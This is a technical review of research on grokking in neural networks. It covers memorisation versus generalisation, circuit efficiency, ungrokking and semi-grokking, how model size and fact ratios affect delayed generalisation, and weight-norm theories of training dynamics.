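Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, measured memorisation by putting random answers in the training data. Their main network added numbers modulo 97 and had 500 hidden units that square their input. They trained it on half of the addition table, about 4,700 sums, and assigned random answers to about 35% of them. A network can fit these corrupted sums only by memorising them, so its accuracy on them measures memorisation, and its accuracy on unseen sums measures how well it has learned the rule.

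Without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation, the network reached close to 100% accuracy on both the test set and the training set, including the training examples with wrong labels.

Doshi and colleagues then asked whether different units were responsible for the two abilities. As the generalising units carry clean waves, they scored each unit by how far its weights concentrate on one frequency. If sᵢ is the strength of frequency i, the score is

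Σ sᵢ⁴ / (Σ sᵢ²)².

Each unit's score is its inverse participation ratio, which is 1 for a pure wave and 0.1 for a unit with equal strength at ten frequencies. The scores fell into two groups, one high and one low. When the researchers deleted units one at a time from the lowest score upwards, accuracy on the corrupted sums declined steadily, but accuracy on the test set and the uncorrupted training sums stayed high. When they deleted from the highest score downwards, the network kept giving the wrong answers it had memorised but lost the ability to add.

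Stronger weight decay reduced memorisation. At a strength of 5, the network memorised only some of the corrupted answers. At 15 it memorised almost none and gave the true answers to the corrupted training sums, although it had never seen those answers, so its training accuracy was about 65% and its test accuracy was 100%. At 20 it went through the same stages, but then lost the ability both to memorise and to generalise as its weights shrank towards zero.

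Dropout, like weight decay, left few low-scoring units. With batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each unit's activity, the memorising units remained, but the layer learned to reduce their output. A network can therefore suppress its memorised answers without removing the weights that produce them. However, in the one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks also tested, only weight decay completely eliminated the memorised answers.

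The most important result here is that, with regularisation, the network grokked before it unlearned the corrupted answers. It first reached high accuracy on both the training and the test set. Its training accuracy then dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65% when it unlearned the corrupted answers. Test accuracy could therefore rise while the network still remembered them.

### Does cleanup cause the jump?

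Test accuracy depends on how strongly the generalising circuit influences the logits relative to the memorised part of the network. Suppose that on an unseen pair the circuit adds an amount G to the right answer's logit, while the memorised part adds random noise of typical size M to all 113 logits. The network is correct about 8% of the time when G equals M, and about 91% of the time when G is four times M. The accuracy curve would look the same whether the circuit's contribution grew fourfold, the noise shrank to a quarter, or each changed by a factor of two.

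An experimenter could separate these possibilities by preventing the removal. One way is to take the memorised part of the logits from just before the jump and add it, at full size, to the generalising part from each later epoch. If accuracy still rose at about the same time, growth of the circuit would be enough to explain the jump. If it rose much later, removal would have made the jump happen earlier. If it never rose, removal would be necessary, at least in that network. Another way is to switch off weight decay at epoch 9,400, though this would also change how the circuit develops afterwards.

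Training without weight decay from the start cannot isolate weight decay's effect on cleanup. When Nanda and colleagues did this, the network did not grok and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the generalising circuit never formed. Varying the strength of weight decay has a similar problem, since it can affect both the growth of that circuit and the removal of memorisation. Nanda and colleagues report that weaker decay delayed grokking, but the epoch counts in the same passage show the opposite.

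The opposite experiment removes the memorised part early. Restricted loss, which is calculated using only the network's key frequencies, comes close to doing this. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy under the same restriction also rose before the full network's did, and they took this to show that the network learns a general solution before it removes the noise. High restricted accuracy is weaker evidence, because the waves at those frequencies average over training pairs, but restricted loss also began to fall before test loss. Both measures depend on hindsight, since the researchers took the frequencies from the finished network. Still, together they make a good case that, at some point before the jump in test accuracy, removing the memorised part would have been enough to improve performance on unseen pairs.

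A network need not remove most of what it has memorised in order to generalise. Doshi and colleagues' unregularised network generalised almost perfectly while it still had some 1,650 wrong answers memorised. This may not carry over to ordinary grokking, for two reasons. First, memorising units keep lowering the training loss when some labels are wrong, whereas with correct labels they become redundant once the network has learned the rule. Second, the network may have discarded its memory of the ordinary sums when it began to generalise and kept only the exceptions. Deleting the generalising units also lowered accuracy on the uncorrupted training sums, so by then the network was no longer answering those from memory.

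*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports a related effect in networks that classify handwritten digits, which showed delayed resistance to adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network). Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 60,000 images made this resistance appear earlier when the labels were correct and later when they were random. This would be expected if memorised material holds a network back. But random labels might also slow the learning of useful features, in which case the removal of memorised material would have little to do with the delay.

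On this evidence, removing memorised answers probably makes the jump in test accuracy happen earlier when the circuit is still weak compared with the memorised noise. High test accuracy does not seem to require this removal in general, and a strong enough circuit can outweigh memorised answers that are still present.

The memorising and generalising parts of a network may also overlap, so that it can't simply discard one and keep the other. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models that had memorised wrong labels in reasoning tasks. Erasing the intermediate result that a model used to reason its way to correct answers also disrupted its memorised wrong answers, though less than the correct ones, so the memorisation relied partly on the generalising circuit. On AXRP, Nanda wasn't sure whether training on modular addition scales one module down and another up, or reuses the memorising weights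 to build the algorithm.

### Why the jump is sudden

If both growth and removal are gradual, they do not by themselves explain why accuracy jumps so quickly. Competition between G and M partly explains it, because accuracy rises steeply over a fairly narrow range of their ratio. Nanda offered several guesses on AXRP but said he did not consider the question rigorously answered.

One is a feedback loop. The training loss keeps the memorising weights in place for as long as they help with the training examples. As the circuit takes over, they help less, until weight decay starts to shrink them. They then help even less and shrink faster.

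The settings of the main run make this plausible. Weight decay removed 0.1% of every weight at each step, so a weight with no support from the training loss would lose half its size in about 700 steps and 99% in about 4,600, which is also the length of the cleanup phase. Over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the same weight would have shrunk to about 0.03% of its original size. Any sizeable memorising weights still present at epoch 9,400 must therefore have had support from the training loss for much of that time. This fits the feedback loop, but it doesn't show that losing those weights caused the rise in test accuracy.

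Nanda also suspected that the optimiser, AdamW, played a role. AdamW averages recent gradients before using them to update the weights but applies weight decay immediately, and this mismatch may have effects that nobody in the project had worked out.

His last guess is that circuits naturally form abruptly. If each part of a circuit is useful only when the others are present, learning starts slowly and speeds up as the parts improve one another. Nanda and colleagues have some evidence for this from tasks where memorisation plays no part. They trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, drawing new sums at every step from about ten billion possible pairs, so it almost never saw the same pair twice. Training and test loss were identical throughout, and there was no grokking, but the loss still fell in abrupt drops as the network learned different digits of the answer. When they restricted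 training to 700 fixed examples, the network grokked. Abrupt improvement can therefore happen without any memorisation to clean up, which makes it harder to treat a sharp jump as a sign of cleanup.

In the paper's appendix, Nanda and colleagues describe their account of why grokking happens as speculation, with only suggestive evidence. They also concede that their measures have no known threshold at which grokking should occur. Nanda told the AXRP podcast that he had once tried to forecast grokking by extrapolating from the logits. As he remembered it, he predicted at epoch 8,000 that grokking would happen at epoch 11,000, and it happened at about 10,500. But the method worked only when he used data from the whole run, including the part he was trying to predict.

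## Circuit efficiency as the reason generalisation wins

Measurements of the three phases show an addition algorithm growing while memorised answers fade, but they don't show why a network should replace one with the other when both get every training example right. Varma and colleagues propose that the algorithm is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same logits from smaller weights. A network under weight decay can therefore lower its loss by strengthening the algorithm and weakening its memorised answers. They used this idea to predict two kinds of behaviour that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported, and then found both in experiments.

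### What efficiency means

Cross-entropy loss drives a network towards larger logits, which require larger weights, while the weight-decay penalty, (α/2)‖θ‖², shrinks the weights. During training, each circuit separately settles at the size where these two effects balance. Circuits that produce larger logits for a given parameter norm settle at a larger size.

Varma and colleagues compare circuits by scaling them to give the same average logit and then measuring the weight norm, P, that each one needs. The circuit with the lower P is more efficient. They didn't use the ratio of logit to norm because it can change as a circuit is scaled up, even though the circuit still does the same thing.

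They argue that grokking needs three conditions.

1. Two kinds of circuit fit the training data, one that generalises and one that memorises.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

In this theory, efficiency determines which circuit the network ends up using, and the delay occurs because the generalising circuit develops more slowly. So even if the theory is right, simplicity explains only the final outcome. Varma and colleagues list the slow development of generalising circuits among their open questions.

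### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that these conditions are enough, they built a model from two fixed lookup tables instead of a real network. On a training example, both tables give a score of 1 to the right answer and 0 to the other 112. On an unseen example, the generalising table picks the right answer, while the memorising table picks a wrong one. Training can change only the tables' weights, w_G and w_M, and the logits are the sum of the weighted scores.

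They controlled the speed of learning by making each weight the product of two numbers, so that the gradient on either number is proportional to the other. One number starts at 0 for both tables, and the other starts at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the generalising table. This makes the generalising weight grow about 40,000 times more slowly at first. They also made the memorising table half as efficient by setting its P to 2, compared with 1 for the generalising table.

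This model groks. The memorising table dominates early, and test loss is high. By about step 2,500, the generalising table is growing noticeably. It then replaces the memorising table, and the total norm falls because the generalising table needs less norm.

When they raised the penalty on the generalising table to 4, the table never grew, and test loss stayed high. When they gave both tables the same starting values, test loss fell along with training loss, with no delay. They didn't simulate the remaining case, a model without a generalising table, but nothing in such a model could bring test loss down.

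Varma and colleagues present the simulation as a check on their reasoning, not as a forecast of how real networks behave. They set each circuit's efficiency and learning speed by hand, so the simulation can't show that real circuits have these properties.

### A mixture or a single winner

Whether weight decay eliminates the less efficient circuit depends on how quickly a circuit's norm has to grow with its output. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Varma and colleagues therefore assume that a circuit with weight w has the norm w^(1/κ) × P, and that its share of the penalty is proportional to the square of that norm.

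Suppose the generalising circuit has a penalty factor of 1, the memorising circuit has a penalty factor of 2, and their weights must add up to 10. Both circuits give the same logits on the training examples, so the cross-entropy loss depends only on the total weight, and the best split is the one with the smallest penalty. The table omits the common multiplier α/2.

| Generalising weight | Memorising weight | Penalty, κ = 1 | Penalty, κ = 1.2 | Penalty, κ = 2 |
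|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 46.4 | **10** |
| 8.9 | 1.1 | 84.0 | **42.9** | 13.3 |
| 8 | 2 | **80** | 44.7 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 73.1 | 25 |
| 0 | 10 | 400 | 185.7 | 40 |

With κ = 1, the penalty grows with the square of each weight. The first few units of memorising weight then add less to the penalty than the last few units of generalising weight, so the best split is 4 to 1 in favour of generalising. With κ = 2, every unit of generalising weight adds 1 to the penalty and every unit of memorising weight adds 4, so it is best to put all the weight on the generalising circuit.

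The table agrees with Theorem D.4 in the paper's appendix. According to the theorem, when κ is below 2, each circuit's best weight is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). For two circuits with P values of 1 and 2, the ratio of their weights is 4 to 1 at κ = 1 and 8 to 1 at κ = 1.2, the value used in the simulation. When κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit has nonzero weight.

The theorem gives the split with the lowest penalty but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. At κ = 3, a network that has only memorised has a penalty of 18.57 in this example, and one that has only generalised has a penalty of 4.64. But moving the first 0.1 of weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one raises the penalty to 18.66, so an optimiser that only takes small downhill steps would stay where it is. The same thing happens under an ℓ1 penalty whenever κ is above 1. That might be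 why the networks Nanda and colleagues trained with an ℓ1 penalty never grokked, though this is a guess from a toy model.

Real networks don't seem to follow the assumed power law. In an online discussion of the paper, Varma and colleagues said they had expected it to hold in practice, but nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict it. They acknowledged that their measurements might be wrong. For now, we can't use the number of layers to predict whether a network will end up with a mixture.

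### Why memorising gets more expensive

So far the efficiency of the generalising circuit has been an assumption. Varma and colleagues derive it from the amount of training data. Suppose we add one example to a network's training set of D examples. If the network already gets the new example right, its weights can stay as they are. If not, the network needs extra weight norm to fit the example. A generalising circuit always gets the new example right, while a memorising circuit almost always gets it wrong. So the norm the generalising circuit needs, P_G, stays constant as the training set grows, while the norm the memorising circuit needs, P_M(D), keeps rising.

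With only a handful of examples, memorising should be cheaper. Somewhere above that the costs cross, and the critical dataset size, D_crit, is the point where

P_M(D_crit) = P_G.

The theory predicts grokking well above this size and none well below it.

Suppose the parameter norm needed for memorising grows with the square root of the number of examples. With four times the critical number of examples, memorising then needs twice the norm that generalising does, as in the table. At κ = 1, the ratio of generalising to memorising weight is D/D_crit, so the balance shifts smoothly as data are added, whereas at κ = 2 it would shift all at once.

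The strength of weight decay, α, doesn't affect the best split, because doubling it doubles every penalty in the table. A different α may change how long grokking takes, but it shouldn't change the critical dataset size.

Varma and colleagues also point out that if a task has few possible inputs, even the complete table may not contain enough examples. This could explain why Power and colleagues' networks never generalised on x³ + xy² + y, but so could a limit on training time.

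### Testing the predictions

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113.

They first measured how much norm memorising and generalising networks need to produce the same logit. To get networks that could only memorise, they trained on random labels. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large parts of the addition table and kept the networks in which the kind of waves the addition algorithm uses made up over 95% of the logits' size. They then varied the amount of data, the strength of weight decay and the random starting weights. As predicted, memorising networks needed more norm for the same logit as the number of training examples grew, while generalising networks did not.

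This is good evidence for the trend, but weaker evidence that generalising is always more efficient. Efficiency varied a lot with the starting weights, especially for memorising, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some that generalised. Varma and colleagues suspect that different choices of key frequencies make some versions of the addition algorithm more efficient than others. They also concede that a network trained on random labels may not memorise in the same way as one that is about to grok.

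The next, more surprising prediction was that a network that has already grokked should lose its general rule if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, because memorising then becomes more efficient. The researchers called this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table and then on a small part of it. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell sharply to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining training examples stayed perfect.

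Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. These networks, however, trained only on examples they had already seen, and the general rule still gave the correct answer for all of them.

The third prediction was that the strength of weight decay wouldn't affect how much a network forgets. The curves of final test accuracy against subset size almost coincided for different strengths. Ungrokking also appeared in many of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks tested, and in most of them the threshold again didn't depend on weight decay.

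Ungrokking is hard to explain if the main obstacle to generalising is finding good internal features, because these networks already had them. A random walk among solutions doesn't explain it well either. If networks could wander away from the general rule, they should sometimes lose it without any change in the data, but Varma and colleagues never saw this, even in runs much longer than the time to grok. Ungrokking also shows that the simplest solution need not be a general one, because with few enough examples, memorising the answers requires smaller weights than implementing a rule.

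The last prediction concerned training sets close to the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. If weight decay leaves a mixture of both, test accuracy should rise late but stop well short of 100%. They called this semi-grokking. The theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, because weight decay could also leave only one circuit, so finding it was weaker confirmation than finding ungrokking.

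Semi-grokking was also hard to find, because networks take an extremely long time to grok on such small training sets, the critical size varies with the starting weights, and a slight imbalance between the circuits pushes accuracy towards one extreme or the other. Varma and colleagues chose 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and trained ten networks at each. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one that finished with 83% test accuracy.

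Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of steps and then generalised fully. In one run they studied more closely, with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% near step 8 million, stayed there for 10 million steps, and then reached 100% as the norm suddenly dropped. They suspect the network had found a more efficient version of the addition algorithm, but didn't look inside it to check. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) gives a reason for caution about single runs, because three striking results in that study disappeared when Ootani repeated the training with different random seeds.

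### Where the critical size becomes blurred

The critical dataset size depends not only on how efficient the memorising and generalising circuits are, but also on whether a network starts from random weights or from a general solution. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached roughly 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already grokked kept about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

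On small training sets, the networks that started from a general solution always ended with a lower training loss than the ones that started from random weights. So a better solution existed, but training from scratch missed it. Efficiency can explain why a network keeps a circuit it already has, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will find that circuit.

An ordinary grokking run was also messier than a simple swap of one circuit for another. Varma and colleagues split the correct answer's logit into a part that fits the addition algorithm and a remainder, which they attribute to memorisation. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200. Over the next 1,300 steps both parts grew while the total norm fell, so the network was producing both more efficiently. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500. They warn that this split overstates the algorithm's part, because the two circuits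 agree on the training examples. Still, much of the early fall in norm may have come from discarding weights that neither circuit needed.

The theory has also done better with qualitative predictions than with quantitative ones. In the online discussion, Varma and colleagues said their attempts at quantitative predictions "fell pretty flat".

### The reliance on weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, since other researchers have seen grokking without it. They accept that the explanation is incomplete but don't think it is wrong. They suggest that gradient descent may have its own bias towards efficient circuits, and that the speed of the transition may depend on this bias and weight decay together. That would explain why grokking is slower with weaker weight decay but can still happen with none.

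The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Unless someone measures the extra bias separately, it can be invoked to explain almost any case of grokking without weight decay. The confirmed predictions all come from networks trained with weight decay, and Varma and colleagues make the correspondingly modest claim that efficiency is at least part of the explanation when weight decay is present.

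Later measurements fit the idea that weight decay affects the speed of grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* covers 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers. In its fitted formula, doubling weight decay cuts the time to generalisation by a factor of about 1.6, and doubling the amount of data cuts it by a factor of about four. The formula explains about 73% of the variation between runs.

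### Model size and the race to learn

The theory assumes that generalisation is slow, and it doesn't specify how network size matters. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) applied the idea of competing circuits to networks of different sizes and found that larger ones could memorise more randomly labelled sums. This suggests that grokking should begin once a network is large enough to memorise its training set.

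Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that the capacity to memorise the training set isn't enough to delay generalisation. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half the modular division table, using ten prime moduli from 97 to 139. From separate tests on random data, they estimated that these networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. The smallest networks failed to learn the task. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, including some with more than enough capacity to memorise the training set. Only even larger networks consistently showed a delay.

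Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorisation and generalisation. They measured how long each network took to memorise a random dataset with the same information content as the division examples, and how long it took to generalise on the division task. Small networks generalise before they would have had time to memorise. As networks get larger, both times fall, but the time to memorise initially falls faster, so beyond some size memorisation comes first. Across the ten primes, the size at which the two times cross correlated almost perfectly with the size at which delays began (rank correlation 0.988).

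However, the crossing point was typically about 48% too high. An earlier version of the work for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Song and Ye's *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, placed the start of grokking close to the crossing point. The later version claims only a correlation and notes that the gap between prediction and observation changes with the training settings. When Song and Ye varied weight decay, the crossing point did not detectably improve a prediction based on the prime and the weight decay alone.

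Their definition of grokking is also very lenient. A network size counts as grokking if all ten runs show any delay, even a single pass through the data. At one width for the prime 113, the shortest delay was two passes. The measured times also depend on how runs are scored. Memorisation would have looked two to fourteen times faster if the random-label runs had been scored with dropout switched off. The results are better evidence about when a gap between memorising and generalising first appears than about the very long delays that made grokking famous.

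Song and Ye tested larger primes, which provide more training examples. More examples slow memorisation, and their fitted curves implied that above a prime of about 168 no size of network would show a consistent delay. They still found five cases of consistent delay at 173, 181 and 191, but none among the sizes they tried at 193, 197 and 199. This matches the simulation with equal learning speeds. More data makes the general rule more efficient relative to memorisation, but it can also remove the delay, because the network no longer memorises first.

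Song and Ye's race therefore supports the third of Varma and colleagues' conditions, slower learning. It predicts which solution comes first, not which one persists, so it doesn't test efficiency.

### Counting facts in multi-hop reasoning

Researchers have also used efficiency to explain grokking in tasks closer to language. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. Some were basic, of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". Others combined two basic facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". They then tested whether the network could complete unseen combinations without writing out the intermediate step.

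In their main run, the network fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it got at most 9.2% of unseen combinations right, and its accuracy on them approached 100% after around 50 times as many steps. They then changed some of the network's internal values to see which ones affected the answer. In the finished network, the lower layers looked up the person in the middle (Michelle), and the upper layers looked up the fact about her. Before grokking, the lower layers could already find Michelle, but this had little effect on the answer. The upper layers learned the second lookup during the delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

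Wang and colleagues compare the memorising and generalising circuits by counting the facts each has to store. With 2,000 people and 20 facts about each, there are 40,000 basic facts. Their main run had about 7.2 combined facts for every basic one. A memorising circuit has to store both kinds, about 314,000 facts in all. The generalising circuit stores at most two copies of the basic facts, one for each lookup, for a total of 80,000.

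If people are added and the ratio of combined to basic facts stays the same, the storage needed for memorising and for generalising grows in proportion, so memorising still needs about four times as much. If the ratio rises to 18, memorising needs more than nine times as much. Consistent with this, the ratio strongly affected how soon the network generalised in the experiments, while the number of people made little difference. At a ratio of 18, the network got 96.7% of unseen combinations right before it had finished fitting the training data.

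Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to replace the idea of a critical dataset size with a critical data distribution, but the two accounts seem to disagree less than that suggests. Varma and colleagues assumed that a generalising circuit doesn't become less efficient as the data grows, which is reasonable for addition, where one rule covers the whole table. A network that answers questions about people has to store the basic facts however well it reasons, so its generalising circuit becomes less efficient with every new person. The assumption of fixed efficiency fails here, but we can still compare the efficiency of the generalising and memorising circuits.

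The same reasoning explains where the network failed. Wang and colleagues showed the network some basic facts only on their own, never in combination. Even after two million steps, it couldn't combine them, because nothing in training had rewarded it for storing a second copy of those facts in its upper layers. When the upper and lower layers shared their weights, so that one copy could serve both lookups, the network slowly learned to combine them. In another task, the network compared two people's ages, which it could look up in parallel, and it succeeded without shared weights.

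However, a count of facts is only a rough substitute for efficiency, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure how much norm each circuit needs for a given logit. They found that stronger weight decay sped up grokking, as the theory predicts, but most theories in which weight decay plays some part would predict the same.

Later researchers have used the ratio as a practical guide. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) calculates it separately for each type of relation and gives thresholds of about 3.6 for slow generalisation and up to 18 for faster. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), natural text often has too few combined facts, but adding synthetic ones can raise the ratio far enough.

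Other results fit less well. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers whose layers share weights used the same reasoning path before and after grokking when the questions resembled their training data. On that account, the reasoning structure forms early, and grokking consists of connecting memorised facts to it. The paper also reports that a network can grok without the generalising circuit and have the circuit without grokking. Wang and colleagues mostly studied ordinary transformers, so this doesn't refute them, but it would be wrong to describe the weight-sharing networks as having two separate circuits that compete for weight.

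In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), small networks got stuck with the less efficient solution. Their training data had ten combined questions for every basic one, which encouraged them to memorise combined answers at the expense of basic facts. They never generalised, and they stored much less information than networks that did. The proposed explanation is that memorised answers had filled their capacity, so they would have had to get worse at questions they could already answer before they could learn the basic facts that reasoning requires.

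## Falling weight norm as the driver and the clock

Circuit efficiency gives a reason for weight decay to favour a general rule, but it doesn't predict how long the network will take to learn one. *Omnigrok*, an earlier paper by Liu and colleagues, proposes that the delay lasts until the weight norm falls to a moderate level. Researchers have since turned this idea into theorems and formulas and tested it by holding the norm fixed during training. The evidence that the norm determines when a network groks is much stronger than the evidence that a low norm is why the final solution generalises.

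### The band of norms in Omnigrok

Liu and colleagues trained networks while rescaling the weights after every step to keep each network at a chosen norm. They plotted the final losses against the norm. The training loss was L-shaped, high at small norms, where the network couldn't fit the data, and close to zero beyond a certain point. The test loss was U-shaped and lowest in a band around some norm w_c. Above the band, many settings of the weights fit the training data but fail on unseen examples.

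Suppose a network starts above the band, at norm w₀. It quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data, and the gradient of the loss almost vanishes. If weight decay of strength γ then shrinks the weights unopposed, the norm falls as w₀ exp(−γt) and reaches the band at

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Halving the weight decay doubles this time. Doubling the starting norm only adds 0.69/γ to it.

They checked this with a small network that had to imitate another network from 100 examples. With initial weights half the usual size, it generalised quickly at every strength of weight decay they tried. With initial weights twice the usual size, it generalised only with weight decay, and the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the strength of the decay, while the time to fit the training data stayed the same.

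They used the same reasoning to produce grokking in ordinary data, where it rarely appears. For handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. For film reviews, they used 1,000 examples and initial weights six times the usual size. The network fitted these reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000. For predicting a property of molecules, they tripled the initial weights, and the test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000. Networks trained on the reviews or the molecules showed no such delay with ordinary initial weights.

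Arithmetic tasks grok without enlarged initial weights, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings. A network with disorganised embeddings needs large weights to fit the sums, so its weight norm rises while it memorises. Once the embeddings are organised, the network can fit the sums with much smaller weights. When Liu and colleagues confined an arithmetic network to a small weight norm, grokking almost disappeared.

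These experiments are good evidence that large weights can delay generalisation. They are less convincing evidence for the band itself, because each point on the U-shaped curve shows a network's performance when training stopped. A high-norm network that would have generalised after ten times as many steps therefore looks the same as one that never would.

### Down the zero-loss manifold

The formula in *Omnigrok* treats weight decay as shrinking all the weights together, but a network that did this would soon stop fitting its training data. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025), a peer-reviewed NeurIPS conference paper, derives the path the weights take instead. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025), a preprint from about the same time, reaches a very similar result.

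Both papers study gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In Boursier and colleagues' notation, the weights w obey

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the training loss and λ is the strength of weight decay. They prove that training splits into two phases as λ approaches zero. At first the weights follow the path they would take without any weight decay, until they reach a manifold of settings where the training loss is at a minimum. For a large network this is usually the zero-loss manifold. Then, over times of about 1/λ, they drift along the manifold in the direction that lowers the norm most steeply.

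To see why, we can split the pull of weight decay into two parts, one along the zero-loss manifold and one perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part pulls the network off the manifold, but even a slight move raises the loss, and the gradient pushes the network back. Nothing opposes the part along the manifold, because the loss is flat there. This argument requires the loss gradient near the manifold to be almost perpendicular to it, which Musat proves. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the manifold is smaller than a constant times the distance from the manifold.

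The slow phase therefore follows

dw/ds = −P(w)w, with s = λt,

where P(w) keeps only the directions along the manifold. Since λ appears only in the rescaled time s, halving it doubles the time the network takes to cover the same path. In actual training, t is roughly the learning rate η multiplied by the number of steps, so a time of 1/λ corresponds to about 1/(ηλ) steps.

Musat gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A model with three weights must learn to add three numbers, and it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Its only training example has all inputs equal to 1 and a target of 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example, so the zero-loss manifold is a plane. Only the weights (1, 1, 1) give the correct sum for all inputs.

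Suppose the model has reached (3, 0, 0). It fits its training example, but it triples the first number and ignores the others. Weight decay pulls it by

−λ(3, 0, 0) = −λ(1, 1, 1) − λ(2, −1, −1).

The direction (1, 1, 1) is perpendicular to the plane, so the loss cancels that part of the pull. The other part lies in the plane, because its entries sum to zero. The first weight therefore falls and the other two rise:

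w(t) = (1, 1, 1) + exp(−λt) × (2, −1, −1).

The squared norm falls from 9 to 3, and the error on every unseen input shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt). For the inputs 5, 1 and 2, the model initially outputs 15 instead of 8, an error of 7. The error falls to 0.7 after a time of 2.3/λ, and to 0.07 after another 2.3/λ.

With λ = 0.01, each tenfold reduction takes 230 units of time. A model that starts off the plane, trained on squared error, reduces the error on its training example tenfold in only about 0.4 units. Learning the rule is thus about 600 times slower than fitting the data, although both happen smoothly. Musat ran the model from four starting points, and each time it went to the plane first and then straight towards (1, 1, 1). (Musat defines λ so that it counts double, which makes the slow phase twice as fast for the same stated value.)

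In their proofs, Boursier and colleagues assume that the loss is smooth, that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay, and that the minima form a smooth manifold, with the loss curving upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction off it. Musat assumes squared-error loss, a smooth network, and enough parameters to fit all the training data without learning any structure. Under these conditions, for almost every choice of target values, the zero-loss set has no singular points, such as places where it crosses itself.

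The proof by Boursier and colleagues requires the weights to stay bounded, which excludes most of the runs used to study grokking. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so without weight decay the weights grow forever, and there is no zero-loss manifold at any finite distance. Boursier and colleagues regard classification as an open problem. Their proof also excludes ReLU networks, which aren't smooth, but they trained one on ten points from a simple curve and observed the same two phases.

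Musat tested whether real training follows the predicted direction, using small ReLU networks that learned modular addition with squared-error loss. At each step he compared the change in the weights with an estimate of the direction along the manifold that lowers the norm fastest. The two matched most closely during the grokking stage.

Boursier and colleagues claim that, to their knowledge, regression tasks (predicting a number instead of a category) cannot grok without weight decay. This claim also seems too strong, because the molecule experiment in *Omnigrok* was a regression task and showed a delayed drop in test loss with weight decay set to zero. Liu and colleagues inferred that something else in training must have acted as a regulariser.

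### Why the theorem does not predict a lower test loss

Boursier and colleagues point out that their theorem does not by itself imply that test loss will fall. The equation for the weights depends only on the training loss and the weight decay, not on the unseen examples or the rule that produced the labels. If we change the rule but keep the same training examples, the network follows exactly the same path.

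Go back to the model with three weights, and suppose that the correct rule is now "three times the first number". The single training example fits this rule too, since three times 1 is 3. At (3, 0, 0) the model is already perfect. Weight decay still moves it to (1, 1, 1), and this time it gets worse. If the test inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the average squared error changes as follows:

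- if the rule is addition, it falls from 6 towards 0, as 6 exp(−2λt);
- if the rule is tripling, it rises from 0 towards 6, as 6(1 − exp(−λt))².

The norm falls in the same way in both cases. A falling norm explains better test results only if we also assume that the rule we want the network to learn is the one that fits the training data with the smallest weights. Whether this is true depends on the task and the architecture.

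The drift along the manifold may not reach the smallest norm either. Boursier and colleagues prove only that, for small λ, the network ends up near points where, to first order, moving along the manifold no longer reduces the norm. Such a point can be a local minimum, with a smaller norm elsewhere on the manifold.

They also give a case where the extra premise is true. A model saw half the entries in a 20 × 20 table of numbers and had to fill in the rest. The full table had rank 3, meaning that only three of its singular values were nonzero. The model represented the table as a product of two thinner matrices. In this setup, lowering the squared norm of the weights also tends to lower the sum of the table's singular values, which pushes small ones to zero. The model soon fitted the visible entries with a table that had too many large singular values. Over a much longer time, all but three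 of them decayed. Because the full table had low rank, lowering the norm helped the model recover the hidden entries.

For modular addition, Musat has more direct evidence. He simulated a two-layer network whose second layer always has the smallest weights that fit the training sums exactly, given the first layer. Training loss is therefore zero from the beginning. The first layer then moves so as to reduce

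‖W₁‖² + Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y),

where W₁ holds the first layer's weights, H the activity of the hidden units on the training sums, and Y the correct answers. The second term is the squared norm of the second layer, so the simulation does nothing except reduce the total norm of a network that already fits its data.

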